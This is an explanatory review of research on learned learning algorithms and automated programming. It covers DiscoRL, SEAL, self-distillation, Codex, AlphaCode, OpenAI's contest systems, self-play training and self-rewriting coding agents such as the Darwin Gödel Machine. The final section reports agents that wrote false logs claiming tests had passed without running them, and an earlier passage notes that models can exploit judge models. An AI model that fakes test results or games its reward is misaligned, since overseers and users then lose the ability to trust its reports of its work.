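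3. Gradient descent moves each agent towards its targets.
4. The outer loop measures how well the agents now play and works out how the meta-network should change to make them play better.
5. After many rounds the meta-network is frozen, and it can train new agents from scratch on new games.

Human designers still supplied the agents' networks, the games, the rewards, the gradient descent in step 3 and the whole outer loop. The learned part is what the agents predict and how they learn from those predictions, which researchers had argued over most. The extra predictions tracked events such as large upcoming rewards.

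The version called Disco57 was trained on 57 Atari games. The *Nature* paper compares it with earlier rules on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, averaging the middle half of the results. A reader's summary, *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its score as 13.86, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. A human-designed algorithm from Clark's *Beyond the Rainbow* (2025), built to run on a desktop PC, scores 7.6 on 60 Atari games after 12 hours of training, but the two set-ups differ too much for the gap to measure the quality of the rules.

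Disco57 was also scored on the games it trained on. Each agent started from scratch, so the rule had not memorised how to play them, but it may suit Atari games particularly well, so its results on other games are a better test. Oh and colleagues report that Disco57 did well on other collections of games without further training. A second version, Disco103, also trained on two of those collections and did even better. Both versions worked on games outside their training, such as NetHack, which has very different inputs and actions. The rule kept improving as the number and variety of training games grew, much as the transformer did with more tasks.

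This is the best evidence so far for the first condition of step 2, that better learning algorithms exist than the ones people have found. The second condition is harder to meet. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best rule, and that Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's specialised processors for 60 hours. A large company can afford that, but a step in an Atari game uses few resources compared with almost anything a programmer does.

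### Tests of DiscoRL by other researchers

Gaspard, an independent researcher, replaced the human-designed training games with games that random neural networks generate. This is a small version of Clune's third pillar. He picked sixteen generated games where learning clearly helps, trained a new rule on them for 225 million steps, and then tested it on six ordinary games. He also ran Disco103 and DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm from 2015, on the same six. The table gives average scores over five agents each, and higher is always better.

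| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's rule beats its untrained version in every test, so it did learn something from the generated games that carries over. But it loses to DQN in every test, and it is unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its agents came close to DQN and the other two ended up worse than the untrained rule. Gaspard made only one training run, on a small budget, so the result is little evidence of what generated games could do at DeepMind's scale.

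The Disco103 column is more surprising, because a rule that is supposed to beat human designs did worse than a 2015 algorithm on four of the six games. Gaspard's agents were small, learned for only four million steps and received the four Atari games as 128 bytes of memory instead of images. Disco103 may need larger agents, longer training or different settings. But a general learning algorithm should still work after changes like these, as gradient descent usually does.

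Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired agents that used Disco103 with partners that were learning at the same time, which never happened in Disco103's training. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the gain came from the partner. When the trained Disco103 agent was paired with its original partner, it did slightly worse than before training. With eight times as much training, it overtook MAPPO, a standard human-designed method for teams. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, whereas Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li call their findings "laws", which is too strong for a handful of small simulations, but the results show that a learned rule can work outside its original conditions and that a team's score can hide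 one agent's failure to improve.

Other work uses language models to write the rules. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes complete update rules as program code, and an evolutionary process keeps the better ones. A person can read such a rule, unlike a meta-network. According to the route claim, learning to learn leads to automated programming. This work reverses that order, because a machine that can already program produces the learning algorithm.

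### In-context learning in language models

Language models became meta-learners without being designed to. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, that a large model trained only to predict text could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. They described this as meta-learning. Training on text is the outer loop, and each document works like a small task. For example, if a document is a price list in an unusual format, a model that has picked up the format after three lines will predict the fourth better than one that hasn't. Training on millions of documents therefore rewards picking up new patterns quickly.

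Researchers can now partly explain why this happens. Kirsch and colleagues cite work that attributes it to the statistics of ordinary text. They also suggest that language, like their partly unshuffled labels, contains many easily memorised patterns, which may help a network past the stage where training gets stuck. Another explanation is that the model acts as a mixture of many possible tasks and gives more weight to the right one as it sees more examples. It would then resemble Solomonoff's predictor, though only very roughly.

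It is still unclear how much of this is learning and how much is recognizing a familiar task. The two can look exactly the same, and Kirsch and colleagues could separate them only because they had made all the tasks themselves. Nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the internet. The difference matters for software because a model may need only recognition to write another online shop, but it has to learn something new to work in a company's private programming language.

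Researchers have also begun to train language models specifically to learn in context. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a model that plays several rounds of the same game, with all earlier rounds still in its input, and is rewarded for its total score. It trains on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and is tested on others, such as Mastermind and mazes. The reward encourages the model to explore in early rounds and use what it learns in later ones, which training to predict text does not directly do.

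### What happens when the context ends

Because in-context learning doesn't last, a coding agent might spend a day working out the quirks of a company's billing system and retain none of it the next morning. The scaffold can save notes for the agent to read later, which helps a lot with facts but less with skills. Longer contexts also help, but a standard transformer's computation grows with the square of the context length, and Kirsch and colleagues point out that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples before they finish.

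A model has to change its weights to keep what it has learned. The main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the model learned before, because the same weights store both.

#### Self-adapting language models

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained language models to write their own training data. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage of text, and the model writes a list of its implications. Gradient descent then trains the model on that list. Afterwards the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop reinforces the lists that led to the best answers, so the model gets better over time at writing material it can learn from.

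A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training on the passages. Training it on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Using study notes that the model wrote itself raised accuracy to 39.7%, and using notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model's own notes raised it to 47.0%. When the model was trained on 200 passages together, its accuracy was 43.8%, still the highest of the methods tested.

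Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. A model with one billion weights chose how to vary the example grids and how to set up its own training. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% for in-context learning alone. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, so 72.5% means 29 attempts out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings, and it solved all of them with the best settings that people had found. The model is also tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from its 0% how well larger models would do with in-context learning.

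SEAL is real meta-learning in a language model, but it chooses only the training data and a few settings, and gradient descent still updates the weights. It also needs a set of questions and answers for every passage to compute the reward. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a model to score a single set of notes, and a large model would need far more compute.

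SEAL also forgets. When Zweiger and colleagues gave it one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages got steadily worse, although it never collapsed completely. Its training had not rewarded it for remembering. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each proposed change for damage to existing knowledge and then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it, so it protects old knowledge partly by blocking some new learning.

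#### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, try to reduce forgetting by changing the model as little as possible. They use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. The usual method trains the model to copy the expert's text, which can move it far from how it normally writes.

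In one test, the model chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own and for 100% when it could see an expert's answer. The 100% is less impressive because the expert had answered the same request. The more useful finding is that the outputs of the teacher (the model that could see the expert's answer) stayed much closer to the original model's outputs than those of a model trained by copying, with a distance of 0.68 against 1.26 on a standard measure.

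Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in a row: answering chemistry questions, using software tools and reasoning about medical cases. With ordinary copying, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began, but with self-distillation the model kept all three. This is a clear improvement, but three skills are few compared with the hundreds of libraries and tools a programmer learns over a career. The method also depends on in-context learning, because a model that can't make sense of the expert's answer is no better as a teacher than as a student.

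Later results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method learned to solve programming problems with a better balance between new skill and forgetting than either a standard reinforcement-learning method or copying. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) concludes that such methods are "powerful yet fragile". *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes continual learning in general in similar terms. Methods keep improving, but they still trade new learning against old abilities, or need extra data, computation or model components.

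### Learning "everything"

The forecast that AI will "learn everything" could mean that it can learn any single task, or that it can keep learning tasks until it knows all of them. The work on learned algorithms concerns the first ability, and catastrophic forgetting is mainly an obstacle to the second. A system can be good at the first and poor at the second, as language models are when they learn in context.

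For the first meaning, the experiments justify some optimism. Learned algorithms transfer to tasks outside their training, and they transfer further when the training tasks are more varied. But each system was tested only on the kind of problem it was built for. The image learners classified inputs, and DiscoRL chose actions for a reward. In every case, somebody had also decided in advance what counted as a good result, which the customers Rich and Waters describe often can't do.

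The computing power needed for the outer loop, which Clune also acknowledges, is probably the larger obstacle. Repeating the inner loop many times is practical when learning a task means looking at 100 small images or playing a video game that takes little computing power to run, but not when it means training a large language model from scratch, which can take months and an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can search for better training methods on small models, but they have to test each time whether those methods still work on large ones.

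A meta-learner like DiscoRL that discovers how to train an AI programmer from scratch would need an outer loop that nobody can currently afford. In-context learning avoids this problem because its inner loop takes seconds and its outer loop is the training that companies already pay for. If learning to learn does produce general-purpose automated programming, in-context learning seems the most likely way.

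## Experiments on how language models learned to program

Language models learned to program in three stages. They first learned to predict text that included a lot of code written by people. They then learned from examples of instructions paired with good responses, and finally they practised on problems whose answers a computer could check automatically. Engineers designed each stage by hand, and none of the stages had learning to learn as its goal. If the route claim is right, something like learning to learn should still have appeared, and it should explain a good part of the models' ability to program.

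### Predicting code

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts each piece of a file from the pieces before it, and gradient descent raises the probability it gives to the piece that comes next. Suppose a file contains the comment "return the average of the list" followed by a short function. A model that has learned what an average is will predict the function better than one that has learned only Python's punctuation. So pretraining rewards some understanding of what code does, although no one asks the model to write a working program.

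GPT-3 could write very simple Python programs, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained models of the same kind, called Codex, on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub repositories. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote themselves because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem has a description and about eight tests, and a program must pass all the tests to count as correct.

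The largest Codex model, which has 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, an open model with half as many weights as Codex, solved about 11%. About 8% of GPT-J's training text was code from GitHub. The three networks are similar, so most of the difference in their scores probably comes from how much code each was trained on.

Chen and colleagues also tried starting from GPT-3's weights, expecting its knowledge of English to help. The model learned faster than one that started from scratch, which fits the route claim's prediction that earlier learning speeds up later learning. But it ended up no better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

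When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt asked for correct code. This effect grew with the size of the model. Bad code is usually followed by more bad code, so a model that predicts code well will continue bad code with more of the same.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, partly corrects this. The model still predicts text, but the text now pairs requests with good answers. Chen and colleagues collected about 50,000 programming problems with correct solutions from contest and interview websites and open-source projects. After training on them, the largest model solved 37.7% of HumanEval. Instruction training uses the same method on a wider range of requests. The weakness of supervised fine-tuning is that somebody has to supply the answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the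 most capable models have no stronger model to copy, and that it is hard to collect enough answers from human experts.

### Many attempts at one problem

A model that writes a different program each time can try a problem repeatedly. The standard measure of this, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs for a problem, counting the c that pass, and calculating

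pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. The result is then averaged over the problems. If 50 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%.

Codex's score rose from 28.8% with one attempt per problem to about 70% with a hundred. This measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k programs is correct, but using the correct program in practice requires a way to identify it. The fine-tuned Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests were used to choose the best of a hundred programs. Without the tests, choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%.

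DeepMind built AlphaCode around this idea. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, pretrained it on 715 gigabytes of code in a dozen languages. That alone was enough for very few contest problems, so they trained it further on past contests. For each new problem, AlphaCode then worked as follows:

1. It generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++.
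2. It discarded every program that failed the examples in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them.
3. A second model invented more inputs, and AlphaCode grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs, since correct programs tend to agree.
4. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

Li and colleagues entered AlphaCode in simulations of ten contests held in December 2021 on Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. On average it finished in the top 54.3%, about level with the typical contestant. Its estimated rating, on a scale similar to the one for chess players, was 1238.

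AlphaCode searches for programs using a learned prior, and its success still depended in large part on the search. On a separate set of test problems, it solved 16.4% when it generated 1,000 programs per problem, 25.4% with 10,000 and 29.6% with 100,000. People designed every part of the search procedure.

### Practice with automatic marking

In the third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model no longer needs model answers. It writes its own programs, and a computer marks them. Take a HumanEval problem that asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. There are three tests: the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, a list of five 3s should give 9, and 30, 13, 24, 321 should give 0. A single training step might go like this:

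1. The model writes eight programs. Two are correct. Three add up everything in the even positions without checking whether it is odd, and three count positions from one.
2. The computer runs the tests. The two correct programs pass all three and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
3. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct program scored 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it.
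4. Gradient descent changes the weights to make the correct programs a little more probable and the wrong ones a little less, in proportion to those differences.

Full training repeats this over a great many problems to maximise the expected reward E[r(y)], where y is the model's answer and r(y) is the mark that answer receives.

The effect of the step also depends heavily on the tests. With only the first two tests, the programs that don't check for odd numbers would pass too, and the step would make that mistake more common.

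If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *ZeroCoder* (2026) describes how such problems can destabilise training. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start with problems the model can already solve occasionally. The first two stages give the model that ability, which is one reason engineers normally complete those stages first.

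Newer models known as reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and the reward applies to both. If breaking a problem into parts or checking an answer tends to lead to programs that pass their tests, the model learns to do those things more often.

### A hand-designed contest strategy against a learned one

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky et al., OpenAI, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between learned and hand-designed methods in programming. The researchers built a system called o1-ioi by giving o1, OpenAI's first large reasoning model, extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and adding a strategy designed for one contest, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The later and more general o3 had no strategy specific to programming contests.

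People split each problem for o1-ioi into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each. It also wrote code to generate and check test inputs. The system grouped the programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode had done, and ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties tuned on earlier contests. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

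The table shows the Codeforces ratings, from simulated contests that took place after the models' training data ends.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no reasoning training | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi without its contest strategy | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
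| o1-ioi with its full contest strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8 |

The strategy raised o1-ioi's score by about 400 points, more than the extra training on programming had. But o3, which didn't use the strategy, scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi did with it.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi competed live under the same rules as the human contestants and scored 213 of 600 points, around the middle of the field. Fifty submissions picked at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, which the rules don't allow, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. When El-Kishky and colleagues later gave o3 the same problems, it scored 396 within the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

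During training, o3 learned by itself part of the strategy that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. So the engineers' idea was a good one, and o3 could adapt its version to each problem.

The result fits the first step of the forecast, in which learned components replace hand-designed ones. But the two systems differed in several other ways:

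- OpenAI gave o3 far more reinforcement learning than o1, and more training improves scores with or without a contest strategy.
- The version of o3 that solved the olympiad problems was newer than the one with the Codeforces rating, and its training data was more recent, although the contest took place after that data ended.
- The o3 run was a retrospective test, while o1-ioi had competed live.
- People still chose how o3 would select its submissions, though the rule was simple. From 1,024 programs per problem, they took the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

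The existing experiment shows that a hand-designed strategy became unnecessary after enough training, but not how much of the improvement came from learning a strategy and how much from getting better at the problems. A cleaner experiment would also run o3 with that hand-designed strategy to see whether it still helped.

The second step of the forecast, in which the learning algorithm is itself learned, has much less support. People designed the reinforcement learning that produced o3. Through it, o3 learned to work on a problem by trying something, testing it and revising it. This process resembles an inner loop, with reinforcement learning as the outer loop, and is the most plausible case of learning to learn in the history of coding models. However, it works within a single problem, and the model retains nothing it learned this way afterwards.

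### Models that set their own exercises

People still had to supply the practice problems. Absolute Zero tries to avoid this by having one language model write and solve the problems, with a Python interpreter doing the checking. This is a small version of Clune's third pillar, generated environments.

Every exercise involves a program, an input and an output. The program might sort a list and return its first element, so that the input 3, 1, 2 gives the output 1. The model practises three kinds of task:

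- predicting the output from the program and the input;
- finding an input that makes the program produce a given output;
- writing the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer is the same model with a different prompt. Its reward is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 − r, where r is the share of attempts that succeed. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight tries gives the proposer a reward of 0.875. This pushes the proposer towards problems that are hard but not impossible. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

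The next table gives average scores on standard programming and mathematics tests before and after this training. Qwen and Llama are families of open models, and the "Coder" versions had extra training on code.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
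| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7B Coder model's overall average, 50.4, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems supplied by people. But "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. Every model had already been pretrained on a huge amount of human text, and the results depend heavily on that pretraining. The same method, training on exercises the model set itself, raised the mathematics score of one Qwen model by 15.2 points and that of a Llama model of about the same size by 3.4.

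Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A person who could only experiment with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but none of the knowledge built into real software projects. Their system therefore practises on real projects. One copy of the model breaks a project, for instance by deleting working code or undoing an old improvement, and hides the damage by weakening the tests. Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. A second copy then sees the missing tests and must repair the project.

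A model with 32 billion weights gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. Throughout training it stayed ahead of a matching run that used problem descriptions and tests from people. This is good evidence that a model can produce useful practice for itself, but people still influenced that practice. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without saying what kind, the model made trivial one-line changes that taught it little, so they told it what kinds of damage to do. Much of the practice also consists of restoring code that people wrote.

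The gains from exercises a model sets itself often don't last. In one run reported in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), practice on programming problems raised a small model's success rate from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, but the rate fell to nearly zero by step 200. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) traces such failures to the filter that decides which generated problems enter training. Without the filter, training collapsed and did not recover, whatever the reward.

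Other systems stay stable but stop improving. In *SQL-Zero* (2026), a model that writes its own database-query exercises improved in the first round but did not improve further in later rounds. The exercises became less varied, with only 11 of 7,084 at the easiest level, but each experiment was run only once, so it is unclear whether this was the cause. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related failure, in which exercises look different but keep testing the same skills.

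Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero became far better than any person by playing against themselves, and Wei and colleagues hope for something similar in software. In the programming experiments so far, models seem to make good progress on problems they generate themselves, but then stop producing new kinds of problems. Most of these experiments use small models, and Absolute Zero's gains were larger for larger models, so the systems that companies train could improve further before they stall.

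### Transfer between programming and other reasoning

If practice at programming made a model a better learner in general, its other abilities should improve too. Absolute Zero's results in mathematics support this, but less strongly than the reported gains suggest. Zhao and colleagues report that their own models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points, while six models trained on programming problems from people gained only 0.65 on average. Four of those six started from a version of Qwen that was already much better at mathematics, so they had less room to improve. Among models that started from the same Coder model, which is a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues' gained about 15 points and the other two gained about 4.

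Mathematics is also unusually easy to improve in these models. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 points on a standard mathematics test whatever subject it practised, but its scores in logic and puzzles barely changed unless it practised logic or puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern across six subjects. Practising other subjects improved mathematics, programming and science, but did little for logic, simulation and working with tables. The paper also cites a finding that even meaningless rewards can bring out mathematical ability.

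In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 58.5% to between 78% and 84% in every training run, including runs that used mathematics problems or ordinary chat. Training on chat can't have taught the model much Python, so it probably made the model better at using what it had already learned. An analysis of its mathematics answers found fewer reasoning errors, so tidier formatting doesn't fully explain the improvement.

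Training a model in one domain can also make it worse in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on programming improved an instruction-tuned model's scores on most other tests but could lower the scores of a model that had only been pretrained, partly because that model began to give answers in formats the grading program couldn't read. Training on mathematics often lowered programming scores.

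The subjects in which models improve without practice are mostly those that are common in the pretraining data. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities that pretraining has partly developed, so the improvement is weak evidence that models could learn an unfamiliar subject equally well.

### The human record

Language models learned to program through ordinary learning from an enormous amount of human writing and code, which is the obvious objection to the claim that learning to learn is the route to general-purpose automated programming. Codex trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any programmer sees in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student to solve more problems than Codex after one introductory course. A good learner would have needed far fewer examples than Codex did.

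The programs these models write also reflect the record of human programming. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) compared AlphaCode's programs with human solutions to the same problems. Only about 3% of the code fragments in its C++ programs and 9% of those in its Python programs were absent from the human ones. Whole programs were almost never identical, and Li and colleagues also found that AlphaCode did not solve problems by copying long passages. It mostly combined familiar pieces in new ways. Human contestants often do the same, so these findings don't settle whether a model has learned something general. Wei and colleagues likewise argue that newer coding agents, even after reinforcement learning, mainly replay and refine the way people have developed software.

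Defenders of the route claim can reply that the comparison with a student is unfair, because the student starts the course with years of schooling and a brain shaped by evolution, whereas Codex was trained from scratch or from GPT-3. If pretraining is the outer loop, a fairer test is how quickly a trained model learns an unfamiliar library or language from its documentation. On this view, a broad enough mixture of training tasks produces a general learner, even if each task looks like imitation. The small transformers of Kirsch and colleagues are a precedent for this.

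The language model experiments only partly support the reply. Mixed practice works at least as well as practice on one subject, according to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, and o3's tendency to test its own answers would be useful in almost any kind of programming. But six subjects are a narrow mixture, and the models still needed specific practice on logic and tables. For now the simplest account is that most of the models' programming knowledge comes from the human record, while some of their working methods come from practice. Only the working methods clearly support the route claim, though the outcome claim doesn't depend on this distinction.

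### What tests can't reward

Both claims depend on whether this kind of training can work on problems without checkable answers. Contest problems are close to ideal for it, because their authors write an exact description and a large set of hidden tests. Even so, Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of such problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong. They reduced this to 4% by adding tests, which they checked by running 30 correct solutions to each problem. Tests for a program that doesn't exist yet can't be checked this way, because there are no correct solutions to run.

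Researchers also leave out whatever they can't check. Zhao and colleagues kept only programs that give the same output every time, which excludes a lot of ordinary software, such as anything that depends on chance. Wei and colleagues gave their model tests to satisfy instead of bug reports in English, because a computer can't easily judge the quality of a written report. Their model still improved on problems described in English, so some of the skill it learned from tests carried over.

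Outside contests, the tests are often missing or incomplete. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, note that software engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications and that large systems generally have none. They also describe a long-standing problem with programs that repair other programs, which is that the repairs pass the tests they were given but fail others. Vague requirements make this worse, and maintainability and good design are even harder to test. A test can show that a cash machine pays out the right amount, but not that another programmer could safely change its code in two years.

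One alternative is to train a second model to judge quality and use its judgments as the reward. This lets models practice open-ended work, but Zhao and colleagues warn that models can learn to exploit such a judge. The choice of training also matters much more for open-ended work than for problems with checkable answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, models with nearly the same scores on checkable problems ranged from 64 to 79 on a test of open-ended answers, so progress on checkable problems does not reliably predict progress on open-ended ones.

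The model can also write its own tests. *ZeroCoder* trains one model to write both programs and tests, with no correct answers from people, and rewards it based on how the two interact when run. This helps when the request is clear and only the tests are missing. But if the model has misunderstood the request, it can write a wrong program that passes its own wrong test.

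## Experiments with coding agents that rewrite their own code

In step 4 of the argument, the AI system takes over the work of its designers and rewrites itself. Researchers have built coding agents that do part of this. In most of these experiments, the agent rewrites only its scaffold, and the model's weights stay fixed.

### What the agent can change

When researchers say that an agent rewrites itself, they can mean any of four parts:

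- the prompt, which is the standing instructions that the model receives with every task;
- the rest of the scaffold, such as the tools for editing files, the memory and the order of the steps;
- the improvement procedure, which decides what to change next and how to change it;
- the model's weights.

A coding agent that can edit the procedure it uses to search for improvements can in principle get better at improving itself. Without that ability, it may still become a much better programmer, but it will keep searching the way its designers chose. Systems such as SEAL also change the model's weights, but only on a small scale so far.

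The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023, was an early experiment with the third part. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the highest-scoring version. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. The improver got better over several rounds with GPT-4, partly by adopting well-known search methods, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

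Later agents work on whole software projects, including their own code. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two that edit themselves while running. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program in memory, and Live-SWE-agent builds new tools for itself during a programming task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Clune's laboratory and the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep the self-rewriting of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replace its proofs with tests. Their main run used SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from open-source Python projects. It started with one agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite files, but only whole files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

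1. It chose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carried out the request on a copy of its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted 10 benchmark tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the most promising children attempted another 140.
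5. The child went into the archive if it still worked, even if it had scored lower than its parent.

In step 1, each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the weaker agent next. The ancestors of the best agent include two that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have thrown them away.

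The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In that run, the agents solved the exercises with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, but still used Claude to edit themselves. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed, but not as good as the best commercial ones.

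The agent's most useful changes let it view a few lines of a file at a time and replace a single passage without rewriting the rest. They also had it make several attempts at a problem, taking earlier attempts into account, and use a model to choose the best one.

#### How much of the gain comes from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below are for the 50 tasks used during the runs, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

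| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always develops the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always develops the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to step 4. In that version, the agents got better at programming, but the agent that edited them stayed the same. That version still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. So about 60% of the improvement required no recursive self-improvement, only a fixed editor working on an agent that was easy to improve. Recursion added the other 40% or so. That share might grow in a longer run, because the version with a fixed editor stopped improving early.

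Removing the archive hurt performance much more. Without it, a bad edit produces a worse agent, which then makes the next edit, and the system can't return to an earlier version. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change either one.

The headline scores are probably somewhat inflated, for two reasons. First, the system used the same benchmark to improve its agents and to score them. The model that diagnosed failures saw the hidden tests for the failed tasks, although it was told to propose only general improvements, and the system picked its best agent by benchmark score. Second, picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38.0% on the tasks used to choose it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The lower score is still about twice the starting score, so most of the gain was real.

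The second is that the starting agent was weaker than it needed to be. Zhang and colleagues kept it simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. But Anthropic had already reported in 2024 that the same Claude model scored 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, which had a command tool and an editor that could replace single passages. Much of the two-week run therefore went into rediscovering what a competent engineer would have supplied at the start. The Polyglot result is harder to dismiss in this way, because the evolved agent did far better there than Aider, an open-source agent that its developers had been testing against that benchmark for a year.

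#### Agents that gamed their measures

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, describes cases in which an agent cheated by writing a false log that showed its tests passing, though it had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

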